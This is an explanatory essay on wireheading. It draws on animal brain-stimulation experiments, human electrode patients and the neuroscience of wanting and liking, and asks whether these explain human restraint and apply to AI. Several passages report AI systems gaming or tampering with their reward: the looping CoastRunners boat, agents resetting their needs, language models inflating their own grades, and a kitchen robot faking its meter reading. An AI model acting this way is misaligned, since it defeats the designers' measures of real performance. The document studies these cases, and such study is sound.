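# Why humans do not wirehead, and whether the reasons apply to artificial agents

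## What is wireheading, and why is it surprising that most humans avoid it?

Wireheading means producing one's own reward signal directly, by electrode, drug or tampering, instead of through the things the signal normally tracks. A reward signal is the quantity, in a brain or a training program, that strengthens or weakens whatever produced recent behaviour. Food raises it in a hungry animal. Experiments on rats in the 1950s showed that an electric current in the right part of the brain also raises it, even without food. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), describes wireheading as reaching into the agent's head to turn up a counter that registers how satisfied the agent is with its situation. This description fits both animals and machines.

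The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", according to The Conversation's history of the idea, *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*. In the opening scene, which is included in the extract in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* listing, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair. A cord runs from the wall socket to a small black cylinder on top of his head, "a droud, a current addict's transformer". The rat experiments supplied the idea but not the name, though some writers, including AISafety.info, derive the term from them. AI researchers now use the term for a system that takes control of its own reward, which in a machine is a number that a program computes.

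### What the word does not cover

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives a person any experience they like while they float in a tank. The person seems to live a whole life, making friends and finishing novels, and believes it is real. A wirehead gets only the reward signal, without the experiences of a life, and may know that there is a wire in his skull. A person could therefore consistently accept one and refuse the other.

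Ordinary drug use overlaps with wireheading. Tomasik (2014) counts drugs that mimic natural pleasure signals as wireheading, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws the same comparison for "hedonic drugs". That seems right for the part of a drug's effect that acts on the reward signal. But people also take drugs to stay awake, dull pain or fit in, and drinking a glass of wine at dinner doesn't usually stop someone from eating. Wireheading is clearest when the stimulation replaces other sources of reward.

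Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way the designers did not intend. A program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for items along the track, and it learned to skid in a circle collecting them indefinitely instead of finishing the race. The Conversation calls this wireheading, but the score counter worked as designed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Wireheading is a form of tampering. The example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a board-game program that alters the sensor counting its score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) add a practical reason for the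 distinction. Designers can fix gaming by writing a better reward, but to prevent tampering they need a system that has no access to the process that computes its reward.

Agents can both game a reward and tamper with it in the same simple environment. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving three artificial needs, one of which was grasping things. Some agents gamed this by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero, a simple form of wireheading. Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with that action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each reset, every run learned the task. Even without this penalty, the reward did not favour failing the task. An agent that never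 reached the goal could collect at most 0.75 in total, and every layout that Metoyer checked had a route to the goal that earned more. The agents probably did not plan to tamper either, since their behaviour stayed close to random, and an agent choosing at random among seven actions resets its needs about every seventh step, whereas humans have no such action that they could take by accident.

AISafety.info notes that people also use "wireheading" for thought experiments in which an AI with the goal "make humans happy" pumps everybody full of heroin. This is confusing because the humans get the stimulation without choosing it, while the AI leaves its own reward alone. The AI is pursuing its goal as literally stated, so the fault lies in the goal.

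### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent learns from a reward signal, which scores what has just happened. Most such agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan, and use it to choose what to do next.

A standard rule for correcting the forecast is the temporal-difference update:

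error = reward + value of the next state − value of the present state

new value of the present state = old value + error

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates it with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. At first the mouse predicts nothing, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the sound rises from 0 to 1. Next time the cheese comes as forecast and the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the cheese fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and the value falls again. (Practical versions add only a fraction of the error each time and count distant rewards for less.) Value also travels backwards. If a cupboard door creaks before the sound, the creak earns an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 although no cheese has arrived yet, and in this way things that were never rewarding in themselves, such as banknotes, acquire value. The rule has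 some standing as biology: de Font-Reaulx cites work by Schultz, Dayan and Montague from 1997 according to which the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, encodes this error.

Suppose an electrode delivers a reward of 10, while cheese delivers 1. The rule does not depend on where the reward came from, so after one press of the lever the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the lever's value is ten times the sound's.

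*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents that pick whatever brings the most reward, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for them to do. Africa and Ting give a short proof. Suppose the highest possible reward per step is 1, tampering always yields 1, and honest work yields at most 0.8. An agent that works honestly for one step gives up at least 0.2. It cannot make up the loss later, because tampering would already yield the maximum at every later step. The proof assumes that tampering is available in every situation and that the agent chooses by expected reward.

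Africa and Ting also tested this on two small language models. When a model's grade for its own summary served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and quality both reached about 0.20. Some of the gap between self-grades and quality was overconfidence, since models whose self-grades had no effect on reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for models whose self-grades set their reward.

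Human brains also learn from reward, apparently by something like the temporal-difference rule. If this means that people aim at reward, the best life would consist of pressing a button that delivers it. It is therefore surprising that, as de Font-Reaulx points out, people treat that kind of behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. The surprise depends on the assumption that reward is people's aim as well as what trains them, and *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training an agent with reward thereby makes reward its aim.

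### Two gaps

Natural selection favours reproductive fitness, which is success in leaving copies of one's genes. An animal can't sense its fitness directly, so its reward signal responds to correlates, measurable things that usually but not always accompany fitness, such as sweet food and sex. This creates the first gap, between fitness and reward. For example, people willingly use contraception, which lets them enjoy sex without reproducing.

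The second gap is between reward and learned values, the things an agent has come to seek or avoid after training. A parent wants their child to be well and would not settle for the feeling that the child is well. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman told Patel that reward itself produces this concern. He argued that parents who cared only about not hearing of an injury would have behaved in ways that brought bad results, so learning favoured concern for the actual child. Tomasik instead attributes the concern to natural selection, which favoured animals that care about their kin. The disagreement matters for machines because they have no such ancestry but may well have a training history.

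Tomasik models a person's aims as a weighted sum, with illustrative weights of 1 for one's own happiness, 0.5 for each child's and a brother's, 0.3 for a spouse's and 0.1 for a best friend's. He argues that people would stay out of an experience machine because artificial bliss raises the first term and neglects the rest. But the sum favors refusing only if the first term cannot grow very large, since enough bliss would outweigh all the other terms.

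Commenters on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, an online essay about where human values come from, insist on separating the gap between fitness and reward from the gap between reward and what a person pursues. Someone who uses contraception departs from fitness but may still be following reward. A wirehead follows reward fully and probably leaves fewer descendants. Someone who refuses to wirehead departs from reward and, as one commenter puts it, is not trying to optimise the objective in their own brain. Refusing happens to be good for fitness, though few people refuse for that reason.

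An AI system has the same three layers.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the shaping process favours | Reproductive fitness | What the designers intend |
| What does the training | Reward for food, sex and other correlates | The training reward, a measurable correlate of the intention |
| What the agent ends up pursuing | Learned values, such as a child's welfare | Learned values, whatever they turn out to be |

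The Conversation's example of a kitchen robot illustrates the gaps in the table. The owner wants a clean kitchen and rewards the robot for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses. A robot that pours the fluid down the sink is reward hacking, because it exploits the first gap. One that rewrites the reading on the fluid meter is wireheading. A third robot, after months in which scrubbing used up fluid, might have learned to care about clean floors, and it would keep scrubbing even after noticing that it could pour the fluid down the sink. This would be an example of the second gap, which in this case benefits the owner.

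The parallel is limited because designers, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can revise a reward within days rather than generations. As a commenter in the same discussion objects, AI systems also won't by default develop under the pressures that shaped human values. So the fact that people came to care about their children does not guarantee that the robot will come to care about floors.

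### What people actually refuse

The claim that humans do not wirehead is too strong. *When is reward ever the optimization target* makes the safer claim that people usually say they would refuse the experience machine, which offers simulated experiences in a tank rather than pleasure from a wire in the brain. Shulman told Patel that some humans count wireheading among their aims, and The Conversation describes a 1975 philosophy paper whose author imagined a "super-pleasure helmet" and saw nothing objectionable in it.

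Almost nobody has had the chance to wirehead. A few patients have had electrodes in the relevant parts of their brains, but for everyone else the choice is hypothetical. Drugs come closest to making it real. Most people never organise their lives around a drug, but addicts do, often against their own earlier plans. Addiction is only a partial exception to the rule that humans avoid wireheading, because drugs are a crude way of reaching the reward signal and many addicts want to stop.

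The puzzle is why people refuse to try wireheading the first time, since nobody has shown that they could refuse it after trying it. Shulman says that a person can know that one session with a perfect wireheading machine would permanently change his behaviour, and still not want it now. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly predicts that machines would not be inclined to stop once they had found an easy way to get high reward.

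### Three proposed reasons

The proposals below can all be partly true, but each leads to different expectations if it does most of the work.

1. People value experience that is connected to reality. In that case refusals should survive the offer of a perfect device, safe and free of charge, and should turn up even among people whom nobody ever warned. The same people should turn down pleasant illusions as well as wires.
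2. People learn from others to avoid such shortcuts. Refusal should then vary with upbringing and culture, and a new drug should spread quickly until its casualties become known.
3. Full stimulation of human reward is hard to achieve. Stated attitudes should then count for little. Use should rise with the strength and convenience of the stimulus, and anyone with a working electrode in the right place should neglect nearly everything else for it.

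A rat that presses a lever all day is consistent with all three reasons, since it presumably has no views about reality, has heard no warnings, and already has an electrode implanted. Informed adults with access to strong stimulation would be a much better test, but there are very few of them. The second and third reasons may also depend on each other. A drug that takes two years to ruin someone gives the neighbours time to notice and warn their children, while a device that worked completely on the first press would not.

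## What do animals and people do when their reward circuits can be stimulated directly?

The first animal known to seek out electrical stimulation of its own brain was a rat at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner had planned to explore a midbrain system that controls sleep, as Olds recalled in a popular article reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Olds put the rat in an open field, connected its electrode and used a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999). Nobody verified the electrode's exact position, but Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, note that X-ray images put its tip in or near the septal area, a region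 low in the middle of the forebrain.

Olds and Milner then let rats control the current themselves by pressing a lever, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Four rats with septal electrodes spent between 75% and 92% of their time responding, according to the revision notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. With the current off, this fell to between 6% and 21%. The comparison is needed because a rat in a small box will sometimes press a lever even without stimulation.

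*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports hourly pressing rates from later experiments. Rats that got no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that. When the current was on, each press delivered at most half a second of stimulation, and the rate depended heavily on where the electrode was. It reached 7,000 presses an hour at one site in the midbrain and was often about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and other drives. At the very front of the brain, it was about 200. In an early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats worked to get the current at 36 and to avoid it at 11. Stimulating the other 29 had no effect on what the rats sought or avoided.

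Olds also measured how much pain rats would endure for brain stimulation. A rat could press a lever for stimulation three times at one end of a box, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more presses at the other end. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach food. He estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

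But the rats' interest also depended on their hunger and hormones. At some sites they pressed more when they were hungry. One castrated rat pressed for a weak current when its testosterone was high, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its testosterone was low. At these sites, the electrode seems to have reached circuits normally involved in eating or sex, so the current became more or less rewarding as the rat's appetite for food or sex changed.

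Some rats had enough after a while, but others kept going. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another, with a septal electrode, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when Olds left it in the box for 24 hours. Rats also don't always choose the strongest current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation, one raising the current slightly with each press and the other lowering it. Over sessions of four and six hours, each rat switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow bounds.

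### Do the rats starve?

When pressing a lever stimulates their reward circuits, some rats, under some conditions, press it constantly and don't even stop to eat. Those conditions explain much of the behavior. A teaching sheet from ENS Lyon, a French university, repeats the common claim that a rat does this once it has discovered the lever.

The claim that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation comes from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Their rats could eat only during a short daily session, in which one lever delivered food and another delivered brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes generally kept pressing for food.

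Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let a single rat stimulate itself around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day. The experimenters ended the test, and they saw no sign that the rat would have stopped. The rat must have kept eating and drinking, because no rat can live for 20 days without food and water. If it pressed once or twice a second, as Olds's fastest rats did, it spent between six and twelve hours a day pressing, which left it time to eat and drink.

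The two results differ largely because the rats had different amounts of time. If a rat needs 40 minutes a day to eat, a one-hour session leaves 20 minutes for stimulation, and any more cuts into its only meal of the day. With access all day, it has more than 23 hours for everything else, so it can press the lever until it is very hungry, eat, and go back. To survive on the short sessions, it would have to leave the lever before hunger became urgent, in anticipation of being hungry later. The starving rats were therefore short-sighted as well as strongly motivated, and an experiment of this design can't separate the two.

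Short feeding sessions are dangerous for rats even without an electrode. Boakes describes an experiment from 1967 in which Routtenberg and a colleague, Kuznesof, fed rats for one hour a day and gave them a running wheel. Many lost weight progressively and would have died if the experimenters had not ended the arrangement. (The term for this is "self-starvation", though nobody concludes that running wheels give rats irresistible pleasure.)

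The preference for stimulation can still be strong enough that a rat starves within reach of a food lever. The continuous test had only one subject, and nobody varied the length of access while keeping the electrode site and the current the same, which would have been the cleanest comparison. But "rats will starve for brain stimulation" is a poor summary of the literature, because Olds himself found a site where the current was rewarding and also made a rat eat almost 50% more.

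Rats can also make ordinary trade-offs about stimulation. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* (Tedford, Holtz and colleagues, 2014) describes tasks in which a rat chooses between a small burst of current and a large one. Rats choose the large burst less often as it becomes less certain, takes longer to arrive or requires more effort. Unlike food, which loses value during a session as a rat fills up, the current keeps its value.

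### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that in the medial forebrain bundle, the tract of nerve fibres where rats press a lever most vigorously for stimulation, it mainly excites fibres that do not carry dopamine. Optogenetics, a newer technique, avoids this problem by using a virus to give one type of neuron a light-sensitive protein. Researchers then switch those neurons on with a laser through an optical fibre. *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)* (Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi, 2024) lists more than a dozen sets of experiments in which rats or mice worked to activate their own dopamine neurons. The animals did not work to activate one group of these neurons, which projects to the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, a reward region.

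*Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment that bears most directly on wireheading. Christian Lüscher's group at the University of Geneva let mice press a lever to activate dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Each reward consisted of 30 short bursts of laser pulses, starting five seconds after the last press. The mice could earn up to 80 rewards in a daily session of at most two hours, and they were soon earning all 80 in less than an hour. After a month without access, they went straight back to the lever, although it now produced only the flashing light that had signaled the laser.

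After 12 days of training and three ordinary sessions, the researchers paired every third reward with a half-second electric foot shock, preceded by a new warning signal. The shock was mild, but strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar water. After four such sessions, almost every mouse was taking either at least 80% of its former intake or less than 20%. The researchers ran the same test on mice trained to press for cocaine or sugar water.

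| Reward | Mice | Continued despite shocks | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neuron stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 (29%) | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 (73%) | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 (85%) | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation may be much more addictive than any drug. The gap between 68% and 23% is consistent with this, though it compares only one dose of each. The sugar comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because those mice had unlimited ordinary food and lost little by giving up sugar water. Hungry mice working for their only meal would have been a fairer comparison, and some of them would presumably have put up with the shocks too.

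The ten mice that stopped had by then stimulated their dopamine neurons up to about 1,000 times, without a drug to dilute the effect, yet a few mild shocks were enough to put them off. They were as sensitive to pain as the mice that persisted, and before the shocks began they had worked about as hard for the laser, so weaker desire for the stimulation doesn't explain why they quit. Late in training, however, the mice that would later persist had begun to press, as if impatient, during the five seconds before the laser came on, when pressing had no effect.

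Much of the difference in behaviour depended on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps weigh options. When Pascoli and colleagues used a drug to quieten it in 16 mice, only 5 continued despite the shocks, compared with 14 of the same 16 without the drug.

In 2018 the group repeated the punishment test on 109 mice, and somewhat more than half persisted. The researchers then altered the strength of the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. Weakening it made persistent mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening it made mice that had stopped resume. BioEd Online's *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* reports that the change lasted six days. So whether a mouse kept triggering the laser despite the shocks depended on more than how rewarding the laser was.

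Researchers don't know why the genetically identical mice differed. In Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), they offer only hypotheses, such as that each animal's life experience affected how its genes work. The mice had no warnings or beliefs about artificial pleasure, so some restraint is possible without either.

These sessions were short, and the box offered little else to do. Nobody tested whether a mouse would leave the lever for a mate or a litter. The mice that stopped did so because of pain, so they are better evidence that animals will give up direct stimulation to avoid pain than that they might come to reject the stimulation itself.

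### Patients who controlled the current

In 1950, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the brains of patients, most of whom had schizophrenia. In 1963 he described two men, one with narcolepsy and one with epilepsy, who each wore a stimulator with three buttons connected to different parts of the brain. The man with narcolepsy favoured the septal button and said that it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. The man with epilepsy most often pressed a button that irritated him, so the number of presses did not show which button he enjoyed most. The button made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept trying to get hold of it.

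Heath's most famous patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. Charles Moan and Heath reported in 1972 that he pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about 500 times an hour, and protested when they disconnected him. Olds's rats with electrodes in the rear of the hypothalamus pressed about ten times as often, but the devices and electrode sites differed too much for a meaningful comparison.

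That experiment was meant to make a gay man heterosexual. The researchers arranged for a female prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. By present standards, the work should not have taken place. Many of Heath's patients were severely ill and lived in institutions, and it is doubtful that they could have freely refused.

The human evidence is also weak. The best-known results come from a handful of selected patients, and the people who ran the sessions and interpreted what the patients said were hoping for a dramatic effect. B-19 had a history of drug use and serious depression, so he may have been unusually inclined to press. It is still reasonable to believe that he pressed a great deal and objected to stopping, since both are fairly simple to observe, but how much pleasure he felt is harder to judge.

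Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a better-documented case in 1986. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays sensory signals, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the strength of the current with a dial. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current.

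This woman's case is the closest thing in medicine to fictional wireheading. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back a little later. She knew that she wanted two incompatible things. The laboratory rats that pressed levers for stimulation might have been in a similar state, but they had no way to ask anyone to take the lever away.

It is hard to say how typical she was. Many other pain patients had electrodes in the same part of the brain, and Portenoy and colleagues published her case because it was unusual. She was also in severe pain, so she had a reason to keep the device on that a healthy person would not have. Her case shows that a human can fall into compulsive self-stimulation and that a device built for another purpose can cause it, but we can't tell from one case how often this would happen.

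### Patients whose doctors control the current

Deep brain stimulation is a medical treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen brain region, usually continuously. The doctor sets the strength, and the patient can at most adjust it within limits. This makes compulsive use much harder. It also means that observers have to infer what patients want from what they ask for.

In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a patient's request for stronger stimulation. The patient, a 33-year-old German man, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. When his doctor tested different voltages, he felt happier as the voltage rose, but found the happiness overwhelming at the highest setting. They settled on a lower one. The next day he asked for a little more, so that he would feel a bit happier over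 the following weeks. The doctor refused because the lower setting already controlled his symptoms.

The same man asked first for less stimulation and then for more, but neither time for the maximum. He seems to have wanted to go home in a better mood rather than stay beside the machine and have it turned up. In this respect he resembled the two rats with the pair of levers and differed from the woman with the dial. However, he had felt the highest setting only briefly and with a doctor present, and he might have worked his way up to it within a month if he had controlled the dial himself.

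Stimulation near reward regions can also increase interest in ordinary things. In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on three people with severe depression, again with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Within about a minute of the current coming on, one remarked that he was in Cologne and might like to visit the cathedral. Another said she would like to take up bowling again. These responses suggest that effective stimulation in this region does not always make people indifferent to the rest of life.

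The most direct human parallel to the rat experiments is stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle for treatment-resistant depression. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that several research teams have seen strong, immediate and lasting improvement in a substantial proportion of patients. In some cases, symptoms returned quickly when the current stopped and went away again when it resumed. But longer randomised trials have not shown a clear difference between real stimulation and sham stimulation, with the current off. If the treatment made patients anywhere near as eager for stimulation as the rats were, these trials should have shown an obvious difference.

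The comparison between these patients and rats has limits. The patients receive a steady background current, while a rat gets a short burst each time it acts, which is much better suited to teaching that action. Anatomists also disagree about which human fibres correspond to the rat's bundle. A depressed patient who wants the device back on may simply want to stop being depressed. Still, the trials suggest that current in roughly the right place, at strengths that doctors consider safe, doesn't by itself turn a person into a wirehead.

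More recent devices give patients even less control over the stimulation. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a woman with severe depression whose implant delivered six-second bursts near the reward circuitry only when it detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms. Her improvement is medically encouraging, but she couldn't trigger the stimulation herself, so we can't learn from her case how often she would have done so.

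### Before the first stimulation

If people don't wirehead only because full stimulation is hard to achieve, we would expect subjects whose reward circuits are stimulated directly to behave like Portenoy's patient at her worst. The ten mice that gave up the laser and the man who found the highest voltage too much did not. A defender of this view can reply that their stimulation was incomplete and that a better device would have made them all compulsive users. That may be true, but the reply is only convincing if the defender can say beforehand which site and strength would count as complete, because otherwise any subject who stops can be explained away as incompletely stimulated.

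None of these subjects chose wireheading before experiencing it. Olds observed that a rat with a well-placed electrode began to search the box eagerly after its first shock and pressed the lever steadily after the second or third. Before the first shock, the lever had zero value under the learning rule for reward, because no reward had ever followed it. A rat that walked past the lever at that stage was therefore not refusing stimulation, and it came back only after it had learned from the current.

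The patients whose consent was real were choosing treatment for pain, depression or obsessions. Portenoy's patient learned that her electrode would produce erotic sensations only after it was implanted. Her later behaviour therefore doesn't show whether she would have agreed to the years that followed if someone had described them to her before the operation. Most people who say they would refuse to wirehead are answering that kind of question, based on a description and without having experienced the stimulation.

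## How hard is it to stimulate human reward in full?

One explanation for why people don't wirehead is that nothing available delivers complete and lasting reward. Whether that is right depends on what "complete" means. A device might make its user press a button for years without giving any pleasure, or give great pleasure that fades within a week. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, argues that compulsive pressing without much pleasure does happen, and that most of the famous electrode experiments may be examples of it.

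### Wanting and liking

Berridge separates wanting, the drive to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but Scott Alexander (2010), in *Are wireheads happy?*, describes exceptions from his own experience. He loved writing a novel but never got past the second chapter, which is liking without much wanting. In the opposite case, eating the first crisp from a tube greatly increased his desire for a second without making them taste any better.

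Rats can't describe their pleasure, so Berridge counts facial movements to measure it. Rats, apes and newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. An experimenter can alter a rat's brain, put sugar water in its mouth and count the licks again. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) report in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that rats licked their lips at sugar as much as before after researchers destroyed about 99% of the dopamine neurons in the relevant pathways. They also report that mice with too much dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no more liking for it, and that people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give sweet tastes normal ratings.

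Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran a similar test in 1991 with electrodes in the hypothalamus. The current made rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but it didn't increase their liking for sweetness. If anything, they gaped more, as rats do at bitter tastes.

Researchers can increase liking by injecting certain drugs into a few small sites, which Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. Each is about one cubic millimetre in a rat, and might be a cubic centimetre in a human if it scales with the brain. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens takes up only a tenth of that region. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that an opioid injected there tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. The same drug made rats eat two to eight times as much when injected anywhere in the surrounding tissue, including a "coldspot" further back where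 it reduced liking. So a surgeon who missed the hotspot by a few millimetres could make an animal eat far more but enjoy it less.

Increasing liking takes the right kind of stimulation as well as the right place. Dopamine injected into the accumbens hotspot increases wanting but doesn't change liking. The hotspots also depend on each other. If researchers block opioids in the hotspot in the neighbouring ventral pallidum, stimulating the accumbens hotspot no longer increases liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that this fragility may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

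Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot in a region that receives signals about smell. Three drugs injected there raised liking reactions to weak sugar water to between 173% and 198% of their usual level, but none produced any liking reactions before the rats received the sugar water. If human hotspots work like this, a device that stimulated one might make food more pleasant without being able to replace the pleasure of eating.

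That conclusion is tentative, because lip-licking is a reaction to taste and might not reflect pleasure unrelated to taste. Rats also come to prefer a place where they have received opioids in the accumbens hotspot, which suggests that the injection is pleasant in itself.

Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that Robert Heath's patient B-19 felt much pleasure when he pressed his button. Heath said that B-19 did, but never quoted him saying so, and the current made B-19 want sex rather than acting as a substitute for it. They also note that the depressed patients in Germany who thought of visiting a cathedral or going bowling reported no pleasure from the current and usually couldn't tell whether it was on. Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, reach a similar view from animal studies, since the stimulation that animals work for also makes them run about, sniff and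 explore.

It is reasonable to doubt that B-19's electrodes caused real pleasure, but harder to doubt it for every patient. Heath's patient with narcolepsy said that his button felt good, and the woman with the dial reported erotic sensations. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves leave open whether some electrodes cause real pleasure.

If they are right about most electrodes, a person who turns down today's technology may be giving up very little. But that may not be why people turn it down, since few of them have heard of hedonic hotspots, and people who refuse a hypothetical wire are usually refusing one that works.

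### What a burst of dopamine conveys

Stimulating the same neurons can have quite different effects depending on how fast they are made to fire. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues trained rats to press two levers, presented one at a time. One lever earned sugar pellets and the other earned one second of laser pulses to the rat's dopamine neurons. Six rats received 20 pulses per second, close to the rate at which these neurons fire when something unexpectedly good happens. Five others received 50 per second, which is faster than these neurons normally fire but typical of self-stimulation experiments.

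Both groups pressed for the laser when every press delivered it. The researchers then required an average of five presses per reward, and later ten. The rats on the slower pulses largely stopped pressing for the laser, although they kept pressing for food under the same requirement. The rats on the faster pulses kept working about as hard for the laser as for food pellets.

Each reward also had its own sound, which the rats had learned beforehand. In the final test, the researchers played the sounds with both levers available and no rewards. The food sound sent rats to the food lever. The sound for the fast pulses sent them to the laser lever, which suggests that they had a specific reward in mind. The sound for the slow pulses had no detectable effect on either lever.

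The slow pulses still affected learning. A rat that has learned that a light predicts sugar normally learns nothing about a sound added later, because it already expects the sugar. When Millard and colleagues delivered slow pulses as the sugar arrived, rats learned that the sound predicted it too. The pulses acted like the error term in the temporal-difference rule, which corrects a forecast, but the rats would not work hard to get them.

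In recordings from seven neurons, both pulse rates produced about the same number of impulses over the whole second, but the faster pulses produced more of them at the beginning and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. These samples are small, and duration probably matters as well as speed. The mice in Geneva that endured shocks for the laser also received pulses at 20 per second within each burst, but each reward lasted about 15 seconds.

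Copying the brain's natural signal might not be enough for wireheading, because a wire that did so could teach its user many things without giving them much reason to use it again.

### Ceilings, tolerance and surgery

An engineer who has found a site and a frequency that work still faces the difficulty that reward signals travel along several routes. In *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), Pallikaras and Shizgal describe at least two sets of neurons, one using dopamine and the other not, whose signals merge only later. One electrode may drive one route strongly and the other weakly. But brain scans suggest that food, sex, music and the company of loved ones activate largely overlapping regions, so the engineer probably wouldn't need a separate wire for every pleasure.

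Each route also saturates. As the neurons fire faster, the rewarding effect rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. A simple formula for a curve of this shape is:

share of maximum reward = f^g / (f^g + h^g)

Here f is the firing rate, h is the rate that gives half the maximum, and g sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, if h is 50 and g is 4, a rate of 50 gives 50% of the maximum, 100 gives 94% and 200 gives 99.6%. Beyond a certain point, more current adds almost nothing. This limits how large reward can get, but an electrode that reaches the flat part of the curve has stimulated that route in full. Saturation therefore supports the view that infinite bliss is impossible, but not that complete stimulation is impossible.

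Tolerance is a more serious obstacle. George Koob and Michel Le Moal, who developed their account of addiction from 1997 onwards, argue that each artificial high triggers an opposing process in the brain, which starts later than the high, lasts longer and grows with repetition. Suppose a drug lifts someone's mood by 10 points and the opposing process at first takes away 2. The person gains 8 points, then has a mild low afterwards. After months of use, the opposing process might take away 9, leaving a gain of 1 while the drug works and a drop of 9 when it wears off, so the person now takes the drug mostly to feel normal.

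Koob and Le Moal identify two ways this happens: the reward circuits become less responsive, and stress systems that had little to do with reward become more active. In 2002 Serge Ahmed, Koob and colleagues tested the idea in rats that could take cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day, measuring the weakest electrical stimulation of the brain that each rat would work for. In the six-hour group this threshold rose over the days and stopped returning to normal between sessions, as though every reward had become weaker. It stayed stable in the one-hour group.

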